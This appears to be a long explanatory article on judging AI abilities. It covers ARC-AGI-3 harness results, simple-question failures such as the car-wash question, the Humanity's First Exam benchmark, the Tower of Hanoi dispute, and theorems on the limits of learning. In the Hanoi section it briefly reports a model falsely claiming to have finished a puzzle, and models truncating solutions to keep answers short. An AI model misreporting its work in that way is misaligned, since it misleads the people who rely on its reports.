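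That objection does not apply to the Provider Adapter, because keeping a model's reasoning gives it no advice about puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation, but ARC Prize's description of the adapter mentions only how it handles memory and context. ARC Prize now publishes both results and says that they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

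The adapter result is therefore strong evidence that Astra can learn games of this kind. The standard harness did not fully elicit that ability, so its score of 62.7% is too low as a measure of it. The lower score does show a weakness in a different ability, choosing what to write down when only its notes will be kept. A person who forgot her thoughts after every move would have the same problem. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human, should manage under these conditions. It is reasonable to ask this of an AI system, but the human testers did not have to do it.

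It is less clear which part of the adapter helps. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still gained more than 60 points from the adapter. If that setting turns off private reasoning, the gain cannot come from keeping that reasoning, and must come mostly from how the adapter handles the conversation. ARC Prize does not explain the gain, or why Astra did better on the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little.

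Comparisons between models have to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, only the second of which came from the standard harness. On that harness, the best score rose from 7.8% in early July to 30.2% for Opus 5 later that month and 62.7% for Astra in September. The standard conditions also changed slightly during the year. As ARC Prize announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it rewrote the prompt when it tested Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, to explicitly invite models to carry information forward, and it did not retest six earlier models because of the cost. The launch scores may therefore be a little low.

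### Is Astra an efficient learner?

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that AI systems would still need more actions than people even when they could finish the games. The human baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who gave up.

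This is the most direct evidence in the series against Chollet's claim as it applies to current systems. But counting actions measures only the experience a player gains inside the game, and Chollet's definition also includes what the player knew beforehand. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games could learn a new one in few moves, and the score would not reveal the practice. The score also leaves out computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

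Some evidence suggests that practice matters, though it concerns Opus 5. The Decoder reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre. Kamradt replied that the results do not rule out broader gains in reasoning. Both may be right, since a model can reason better and also benefit from practice. To separate the two effects, researchers would need games unlike anything in the training data, which outsiders usually cannot inspect.

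### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

An earlier test of common sense ended just as inconclusively. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of *Winograd schemas*, pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. One sentence says that a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the reader must decide what "it" refers to. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar does not help, so Levesque expected a machine would need to know something about trophies and suitcases. By 2019, language models with extra training on similar sentences answered more than 90% correctly. Many researchers still doubted that the models had common sense, because they made elementary mistakes elsewhere and might have been relying on statistical patterns in text.

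Optimists about AI see this as moving the goalposts, because critics name something that machines cannot do, then decide that it never mattered once a machine does it. The usual reply is that each test was only a proxy task. Readers can judge between these views by checking what the critics committed to before the result.

ARC Prize does fairly well by this standard. It stated in advance, in its paper, that beating ARC-AGI-3 would mean matching human action efficiency on the private games at first sight. When Astra did so on the 55 private games used to test commercial models, ARC Prize said that the model had cleared the bar. ARC Prize had also written in the paper that the gap between AI and people is "definitionally a moving target". Work on a fourth version had already begun at the launch in March, according to TBPN Digest (2026), so it was not a response to Astra. Chollet had said that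 rapid improvement on the test would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize later called Astra's result meaningful progress but declined to call the model AGI.

ARC Prize's changes to the test during 2026 mostly helped the models. At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize later replaced it with the median, which is easier to match, and then added the more generous harness.

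The charge is stronger against the broad conclusions people drew from low scores. ARC Prize designs each version to be easy for people and hard for AI, so a score near zero at launch is partly due to the choice of tasks. It shows that a gap exists but not how large it is in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also raises the possibility that the tests measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. If so, the 0.50% in March was weak evidence that AI systems lacked general intelligence, and Astra's 99.9% is equally weak evidence of it.

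A critic can consistently say that failing such a test shows a system lacks something important, but that passing it doesn't rule out other gaps. A failure only shows this if the test was run fairly, though, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% was at least partly the result of a harness that threw away its reasoning.

ARC Prize does not appear to have released a fourth version as of early December 2026. It has said it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Neither has a natural human baseline like the number of moves in a game, so it will be harder to define a pass in advance.

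## Simple questions that strong models get wrong

Two of the best-known failures of language models involve questions much easier than any ARC-AGI puzzle. When people asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", many chatbots answered two instead of three. The Indian Express recounts that when Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive, they told him to walk.

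In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the term *jagged intelligence* for this mixture of great strengths and odd weaknesses. He contrasted it with human abilities, which mostly improve together from birth to adulthood. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, whereas an AI system may do very well on one problem and fail on a similar one. The term describes the pattern but doesn't explain it, and the two famous failures probably have different causes.

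### Why the models miscounted letters and forgot the car

The spelling mistake probably comes from tokenisation, the step that splits text into tokens before a model processes it. A program might split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" and pass the model a number for each piece. The model doesn't receive the individual letters, so it has to rely on what it has learned about how each piece is spelled. Models that reason before answering can write the word out one letter at a time and count, and they generally answer the strawberry question correctly. However, the answer is now so widely known that a correct reply shows little, and an invented word would make a better test.

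In the repair-shop question, models seem to follow a familiar pattern rather than the goal. Whether to walk or drive usually depends on distance, and 50 metres is a short walk. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this explanation on a car-wash version of the question that spread on social media in February 2026. It cites an evaluation by the company Opper AI in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

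Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven models favoured "walk" over "drive" as the distance to the car wash rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should decide the answer. A model that fully accounted for the need to bring the car would choose "drive" to the car wash at every distance. But the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way on both trips. The need to bring the car made the models favour driving more, but in six of the seven the effect was too small to change the answer at short distances. Those six switched to "drive" at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh model answered correctly, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

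A correct answer to the car-wash question is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that always recommends driving would also get it right. Li and colleagues suggest also asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, for which walking is fine. They wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, reverses the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the more demanding option in 100% of cases where it was necessary, but also in 18% of cases where it was not. Human raters did so in 96% and 10% of cases. The researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed, which raised the human scores.

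These failures don't necessarily mean that the models lack the relevant knowledge. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions that hide an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among distracting numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go along with the plan in 54.8% of the questions. The researchers had selected questions that fooled a strong model, so this figure does not estimate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Another model, GLM-5.1, noticed the problem but went along with the plan anyway in 44.0% of the questions. When the researchers retested cases of this kind without the misleading task, the models often showed that they had the knowledge they needed. This is weaker evidence about cases in which a model did not notice the problem.

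A better prompt can sometimes get a model to use knowledge it already has. In Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the car-wash question in all 20 trials when it was asked without added instructions. It succeeded in 85% of trials when the prompt made it set out the situation and the task before answering. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), used the same instructions with the newer Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly 100 times out of 100. When the instructions were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, its success rate fell to between 0% and 30%.

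A prompt may also just make a model favour driving. Li and colleagues found that prompting made a model better at telling the paired questions apart in only one of twelve comparisons. In the follow-up, however, all 100 correct answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so Sonnet 4.6 was probably not just favouring driving.

The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results do not show whether models from late 2026 would still tell someone to walk. A screenshot without a model name and date doesn't show this either.

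### Humanity's First Exam

Developers can train models on any question that becomes well known, so a good test needs many new questions. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of 544 simple prompts that tests whether models answer correctly every time. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions.

For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media. They built a trial set of 500 prompts, sorted the skills involved into 23 types, and wrote new "seed" prompts that each test one skill. Each seed had to be easy to explain and to solve without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to seem absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's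 Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Flash-Lite.

This process produced 321 seeds in May and June 2026. The released exam has 136 families of four prompts, covering 20 of the skills. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as a seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. In one prompt, the model must count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

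Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on the exam, without web search or code. The top five answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on single attempts. Under the main score, *family pass^4*, a model gets credit for a family only if all 16 of its answers are correct, four for each of the four prompts. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, and Claude Fable 5.2, which was outside the top five, scored 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6%.

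Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, which explains some of this imbalance. But models were still at least about twice as likely to answer a prompt wrongly if it included an image. More reasoning before the answer also helped far less with perception than with text and symbols, perhaps because a model that has misread the picture reasons from the wrong facts.

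### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The gap between 97% and 86% is easier to interpret with two formulas. Suppose that a model has the same chance *p* of answering correctly on every attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and the chance of success in all *k*, are:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

If *p* is 0.96 and the model makes four attempts, the chance that at least one is correct (pass@4) is 1 − 0.04^4, or about 99.9997%, while the chance that all four are correct (pass^4) is 0.96^4, or about 84.9%. A family requires 16 correct answers, and the chance of getting them all is 0.96^16, or about 52%.

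The models did much better than this calculation suggests. Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on single attempts. If its errors had been independent, it would have made no errors in about 70% of families, but it made none in 92.4%. Its errors must have been concentrated in a few families. This is expected, because some prompts are harder than others, and a model that misreads a picture once is likely to misread it again.

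Two imaginary models show how much the distribution of errors matters:

| Score | Has a 96% chance on every prompt | Always right on 96 prompts in 100, always wrong on four |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts | 96% | 96% |
| pass@4 | 99.9997% | 96% |
| pass^4 | 84.9% | 96% |

The first model is unreliable everywhere, and asking it again usually corrects the mistake. The second is perfectly consistent but has four gaps that remain however many times it is asked. The top models in the exam fall between these extremes. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which counts a family as passed if the model gets it right at least once, so none of them got any family wrong every time. Some of those successes may be lucky guesses, since the answer is sometimes a small number.

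Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could still fail most many-step tasks. If errors were independent, a model with 96% accuracy on each step would have just under a 50% chance of completing 17 steps without a mistake. But real errors cluster, so the result depends heavily on whether the task includes one of the model's weak spots. Humanity's First Exam tests only single answers, while ShellBench tests the consistency of agents.

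### How the choice of prompts affects the scores

The exam leaves out seeds that all five models answered correctly in every attempt, so it is not a sample of the simple questions that people ask. This selection suits the exam's purpose of finding weaknesses, but it means that the top models' error rate of 2% to 4% is probably higher than it would be on ordinary easy questions. The published accounts do not say how many seeds were left out for this reason.

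The choice of seeds may also affect comparisons between developers. Two of the five models used to choose them came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If successive models from one developer share weaknesses, the exam contains more prompts that suit OpenAI's models, which took the top two places on single attempts. The size of this effect is unknown.

A second filter favoured people. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had to answer each seed correctly. Even so, the raters averaged 90.8% on single attempts, below the top five models' scores. Nobody appears to have measured how often a person gets all 16 answers in a family right, so the exam does not show that people are more consistent than the best models.

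Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, reports that leading models had made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. Until 15 December, Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong.

### Do these failures reveal a missing ability?

Failures like these may matter even if developers can fix each one. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, the writer Kaj Sotala says they make him think that improving current methods won't be enough. His evidence comes mainly from models from early 2025 and before. He gave several of them a sliding puzzle with named pieces and three empty squares. They made illegal moves, and GPT-4.5 said the shortest solution took 30 moves, although an online solver found one with 15. In a story that Claude was helping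 him write, a character left an item in her jacket pocket and put the jacket in a closet. Later in the scene, Claude had her touch the item in her pocket.

Sotala accepts that a model could easily learn any of these tasks with training, but he argues that, given everything else the models can do, they should not need it. Their existing training has failed to carry over to tasks that a schoolchild could often manage. An artificial general intelligence would have to deal with situations that nobody had prepared it for, so he doubts that models of this kind will become one without a new breakthrough. He adds that he will not change his mind at all if later models succeed at every task on his list. Cheng and Ling found that newer models now reach the goal in ordinary 4×4 sliding puzzles every time, but by Sotala's rule this is no reason to revise his view.

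Other evidence from the same period fits his view. The Yale Review describes a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The kiwis' size doesn't affect the answer, which is 190, yet every model did substantially worse on problems with such additions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that these models generalise dramatically worse than people do.

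Another reading is that the models have the ability but use it inconsistently. Some of Sotala's evidence supports this. When he first asked Claude how to solve such a sliding puzzle in general, it named a suitable algorithm. When he then gave it the actual puzzle, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. He also recalls deciding during a power cut to play a video game until the electricity came back, even though he knew what electricity does. The top models' perfect scores on family pass@4 also support this reading, at least for the skills in that exam.

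The two readings are hard to separate because a model that generalises poorly will also look unreliable when the wording changes. Family pass^4 can't distinguish them because it counts a slip on a repeated prompt the same way as a failure on a variant. Results for each prompt would help. A model that answers the seed correctly every time and one variant wrongly every time has probably failed to generalise, while occasional errors across all four prompts would suggest unreliability.

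A stronger test would follow several generations of models. Each year, researchers would write simple questions of new types, choose which to include before any model had answered them, and keep them private. If Sotala is right, each new model should fail a similar share of the new types, even with several attempts and good prompts, while mastering the old ones. If failures become rarer on new types as quickly as on old ones, and most of the rest disappear on a second attempt, unreliability is the better explanation. Sotala could not fairly attribute that result to training on his examples, because developers would never have seen the questions.

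Humanity's First Exam allows a partial version of this test, since Google has published 112 of its prompts and kept the other 432 private. If future models improve much more on the public prompts than on the private ones, developers have probably fixed particular failures. Equal improvement on both would suggest a broader gain but not prove it, because the private prompts test the same 20 skills and developers can write similar ones for training.

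## The Tower of Hanoi dispute and mathematical proofs of limits

In June 2025, Apple researchers followed their kiwi study with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which made the broader claim that reasoning models do not develop a general ability to solve problems. Its evidence was that the models' accuracy fell to almost zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. Newspapers covered the study widely, and some critics of AI took it as proof that these models cannot reason.

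### Four puzzles and a collapse

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle caused most of the argument. It has three pegs and a stack of *n* disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

To free the largest disk, the player must move the other *n* − 1 disks onto the spare peg. The player then moves the largest disk once and moves the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves needed for *n* disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, so the total is 2^n − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, although no single move becomes much harder to choose.

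The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, River Crossing, and a version of Blocksworld. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap places along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its non-reasoning model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had no tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it included an illegal move.

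On small puzzles, models without reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones both kinds of model scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Around the point of collapse they wrote less reasoning, although they usually had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put a correct algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size.

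### Could the answers fit?

The best-known reply is Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote. Lawsen's first objection was that a complete list of moves can be too long for a model to print. At his estimate of ten tokens per move, the lengths are:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Compared with a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | About 10,000 | 16% of the limit |
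| 15 | 32,767 | About 328,000 | 5 times the limit |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 10.5 million | 164 times the limit |

The longest solution that fits in the token allowance is the one for 12 disks, at about 41,000 tokens. Even that leaves little room for reasoning, which uses the same allowance. No model could have passed at 15 or 20 disks, so failures there are not evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks from the paper.

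But the token limit doesn't explain the main result. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the models reached the limit.

### Puzzles with no solution

The objection to River Crossing was more damaging. Shojaee and colleagues had used a three-seat boat for the larger puzzles, which makes them unsolvable with six or more pairs, but had still counted the models' failures on those. They later dropped those cases too, but pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

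Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases. Gemini had little trouble with a two-seat boat, which can carry at most three pairs across, so the earlier failure with three pairs did not hold for all reasoning models of 2025. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats. That case has a simple solution despite its size, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, a pair at a time, in 197 crossings. Gemini had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and three seats, where far fewer sequences of crossings work.

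The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues partly agree, noting that Claude made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. They suggest that its training data contained fewer examples of River Crossing.

### Models that declined to list every move

Lawsen also argued that some models could produce the full solution but stopped early to limit the length of their answers. In a replication he cites, a model broke off with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". He then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the attempts succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few for a reliable estimate.

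This shows that the models could produce the algorithm, but it is weak evidence that they could carry it out. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and a model may remember the program. Shojaee and colleagues had also excluded code on purpose. They compare their test to an exam in which students must do integrals by hand because the teacher, who already knows the answers, wants to see whether they understand the method.

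Their better reply is that the errors occurred well before the end of the solution. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that had merely stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list. In a case study from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B put disk 5 on top of disk 3 at move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle. Having lost track of the board, it made further illegal moves and reported after 63 moves that it had finished, although the puzzle needs 127.

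Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length objection. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

### Why a small error rate looks like a cliff

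A steady rate of small mistakes can produce the same curve as a sudden loss of ability, which is what the word "collapse" suggests. R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, which take at least 255 moves. If it had the same chance of getting every move right, that chance would be about 99.33%, because 0.9933^255 is roughly 0.18. At that rate, it would solve about 43% of seven-disk puzzles and 3% of nine-disk ones. In 25 attempts at nine disks, we would expect less than one success, and R1 had collapsed by that size.

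Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out an explanation of this kind by setting R1's *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero. R1 still failed, slightly earlier than before. However, this setting only removes the randomness in picking tokens. A model that misjudges the board will still make mistakes, but they will be the same every time.

Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. A steady error rate doesn't fully explain this, because the same algorithm should not go wrong sooner on a taller stack.

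On the fairest reading, several reasoning models of early 2025 failed, under stated conditions, to write out an error-free solution for about eight or more disks. This shows a weakness in carrying out long procedures, but it does not establish a fundamental limit on reasoning and is little evidence about current models. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced valid plans for most of the hard tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set.

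### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reported a complete solution for 20 disks. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, and made a separate request for each of the 1,048,575 moves.

Each request contained the previous move, the current board and a simple rule. If the previous move was of the smallest disk, the model should make the only legal move of another disk. Otherwise, it should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. The model replied with its move and the new board, which the harness included in the next request.

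The harness requested several answers at each step and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the researchers had found that such answers were more often wrong.

Voting makes an enormous difference over a million steps. Suppose that each answer is right with probability *p*, and that all the wrong answers are the same. The chance that the right answer is the first to lead by *k* votes is:

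p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Meyerson and colleagues found that the model got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, its chance of a perfect run would be less than 1 in 10^455. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise that chance to about 35%. Requiring a lead of three would cut the error rate per move to about one in a billion and raise the chance to 99.9%.

The formula assumes errors are independent. If a model misreads a particular board nearly every time, more votes only confirm the mistake. This was mostly not a problem here, though one step needed 18 votes for no obvious reason.

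The result shows what the whole system can do, and the harness contributed most of that ability. GPT-4.1 mini could apply a short rule to a board it was given. The harness divided up the task, kept the record and caught the errors, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues themselves describe this as a test of execution rather than insight. The result is not evidence that GPT-4.1 mini could solve the puzzle in a single answer.

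It does refute the claim that any system built on a language model must go off track after a few hundred steps. It also helps explain the Apple result. The algorithm that Shojaee and colleagues supplied was recursive, so the model had to keep track of which part of which smaller stack it was moving, while the rule in the later study needs only the last move and the current board. People who solve the puzzle also normally have the disks in front of them.

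The method requires a task that can be divided into small steps, where the right answer at each step is more common than any single wrong answer. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important tasks meet these conditions.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A proof can cover every model of a kind, including future ones, while experiments can only show that particular models failed. Almost all current language models are *transformers*, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives each layer more to do at once but does not add layers. A transformer that must answer immediately may therefore have too few layers for a task that needs a long chain of steps, each depending on the one before.

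In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering in one pass can compute only what *constant-depth threshold circuits* can compute. These circuits are networks of simple gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are on. The number of layers stays the same however long the input is. The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows only slowly as the input gets longer.

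A person can easily track a ball hidden under one of five cups by working through a written list of swaps. But if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of this kind can name the right cup in one pass for lists of every length.

Written intermediate steps change the result, because the model reads each token it has written before it produces the next. It can note where the ball is after every swap, and each note gives it another pass through its layers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps:

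- If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups.
- If it can grow as any polynomial in the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a practical computation.

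The positive results show only that some setting of the model's weights would work, not that training will find it or that a trained model will never make a mistake.

These theorems support Kambhampati and colleagues' argument, which is based on the constant time a model spends per token, but only for some problems and only when the model must answer without writing intermediate steps. They do not explain the Apple result, because the reasoning models in that study did write intermediate steps, and each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes only a small, fixed amount of work.

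### Systems that no algorithm can learn from data

Another kind of proof concerns what anyone can learn from data, whatever program they use. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko proved such a result in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (2024), which *Nature Communications* published in 2026.

They study systems that change in steps according to an unknown rule *F*, which takes the current state *x* to the next state *F*(*x*). The learner sees pairs of consecutive states and tries to find the system's basic patterns of change, such as cycles and slow decay. In records of Arctic sea ice, for example, one pattern repeats every year and another fades over many years.

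Mathematicians describe these patterns with the *Koopman operator*, which turns any measurement of the present state into the value it will have one step later. A pattern corresponds to a measurement φ that the operator approximately multiplies by a fixed number λ. After *n* steps, the measurement is about λ^n times its starting value. If λ is 0.99, it shrinks by about 1% at each step. The learner has to find the *spectrum*, the set of all such numbers.

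Colbrook and colleagues prove that for certain broad classes of systems, no learning method is guaranteed to find the spectrum, even with unlimited perfect data. One class consists of smooth, reversible rules on a line segment. They prove this by constructing, for any proposed method, an adversarial system that fits every measurement the method has taken so far but makes its answer wrong.

In the worst case, methods that use randomness have at most a 50% chance of settling on the right spectrum, which is not the same as getting half of their predictions right. The theorem shows that no single method works for every system in the class, though for any one known system there may well be a method that works.

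The impossibility disappears if the learner knows more at the start. For example, the researchers give an algorithm that always succeeds when the system preserves volume, as an idealised frictionless system does, and the learner knows a limit on how far apart two nearby states can end up after one step. Without such knowledge, the spectrum can still become learnable if the learner lets different quantities grow without limit one after another, such as the amount of data and then the number of measurements. Nobody can complete even one infinite process in practice, so this is more a way of ranking how hard problems are than a practical method for solving them.

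The same paper presents a method that trained on a laptop in under a second and forecast sea ice more accurately than IceNet, a deep-learning model, at every lead time from two to six months.

The University of Cambridge said the work shows that even the most powerful AI cannot solve some problems, and suggested that it could help explain why chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude drift or make things up. The first claim is true but could mislead, because the theorem covers every algorithm, not just AI. The second is speculation. Colbrook and colleagues point out that language models also predict one step at a time and that small changes to a prompt can produce very different answers, but they prove nothing about how often a language model is wrong.

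The announcement also links unreliable long-term prediction to chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. But chaos can also make it easier to identify a system's equations from its behaviour. *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (2025) shows that the behaviour of a chaotic system can determine its equations uniquely, while in some non-chaotic systems several different sets of equations can produce exactly the same behaviour.

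### What a theorem can rule out

A theorem is most useful for refuting a guarantee. If a company claimed that its software could find the spectrum of every smooth, reversible system from data alone, Colbrook and colleagues' proof would refute the claim without any testing. A benchmark can't do that, because a later model might do better.

Getting from a theorem to a claim about a particular product is much harder. The result about one-pass transformers concerns inputs of unlimited length. It does not give the number of swaps at which a particular model will lose track of the ball, and a large model might handle every list that anyone is likely to write. A model can also succeed on nearly all the cases that arise in practice despite a worst-case result, as the sea-ice forecasts suggest. And a theorem applies only to the resources it specifies, so it may not cover a system in which the developer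 lets the model write notes or run a program.

Many of these limits also apply to people. Someone who had to name the right cup after one glance at 200 swaps would probably fail, and a scientist who follows any fixed method faces the same adversarial systems as a computer. Even making no mistakes, a person would need about 12 days without sleep to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi at one move per second. A theorem can show that AI lacks an ability people have only if it covers the system as people actually use it and people can do the task with the same information and resources.

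## Whether AI systems can make original discoveries

People who say that language models cannot make discoveries have relied on the models' record so far, since no theorem shows it. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that these models had memorised almost every known fact but had not, as far as he knew, "made a single new discovery". This puzzled him because he thought a person who had read that much would surely have connected two facts into something new. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes the remark and notes that many people were saying the same.

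Cole Wyeth made a stronger claim in 2025 on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that language models had never done anything important, had proved no theorem that anyone cares about, and had contributed "precisely zero" new insights to any science. Abram Demski, who was less sure, asked other readers for counterexamples and offered one he had heard second-hand, about a chemist whose synthesis kept failing at one step until a language model explained the likely cause and suggested a change that worked. The chemist could not find the idea anywhere online.

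The readers disagreed about what counts as an original discovery. One proposed FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote millions of programs, a few of which solved an open case of a known mathematical problem. Another objected that the model was only one part of a larger search system. A different reader pointed out that mathematicians also come up with many half-formed ideas and discard most of them. This reader warned that people who credit every joint result to the human partner will be surprised when a model makes a discovery alone.

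Wyeth gave one usable criterion. A proof of any open mathematical conjecture would count, unless someone had constructed the conjecture for that purpose. The rest of the disagreement came largely from the word "original", which has at least four meanings here.

| "Original" can mean | Everyday example | What a claim of this kind needs |
|---|---|---|
| New to the model | A pupil works out Pythagoras' theorem without having read it | Evidence that the answer was not in the training data or the prompt |
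| New to the literature | A hobbyist proves a small theorem that nobody has published | A thorough search for earlier solutions |
| Important | A chemist finds a much cheaper way to make a common drug | The judgement of experts, sometimes over years |
| Chosen without human direction | A biologist notices an odd result and decides to pursue it | A record of who chose the problem, the method and the results to keep |

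### From literature search to new proofs

Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the many unsolved problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems on the list. Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the problems. Finding these papers was useful, but the solutions were not new, so the episode didn't refute any of the sceptical claims.

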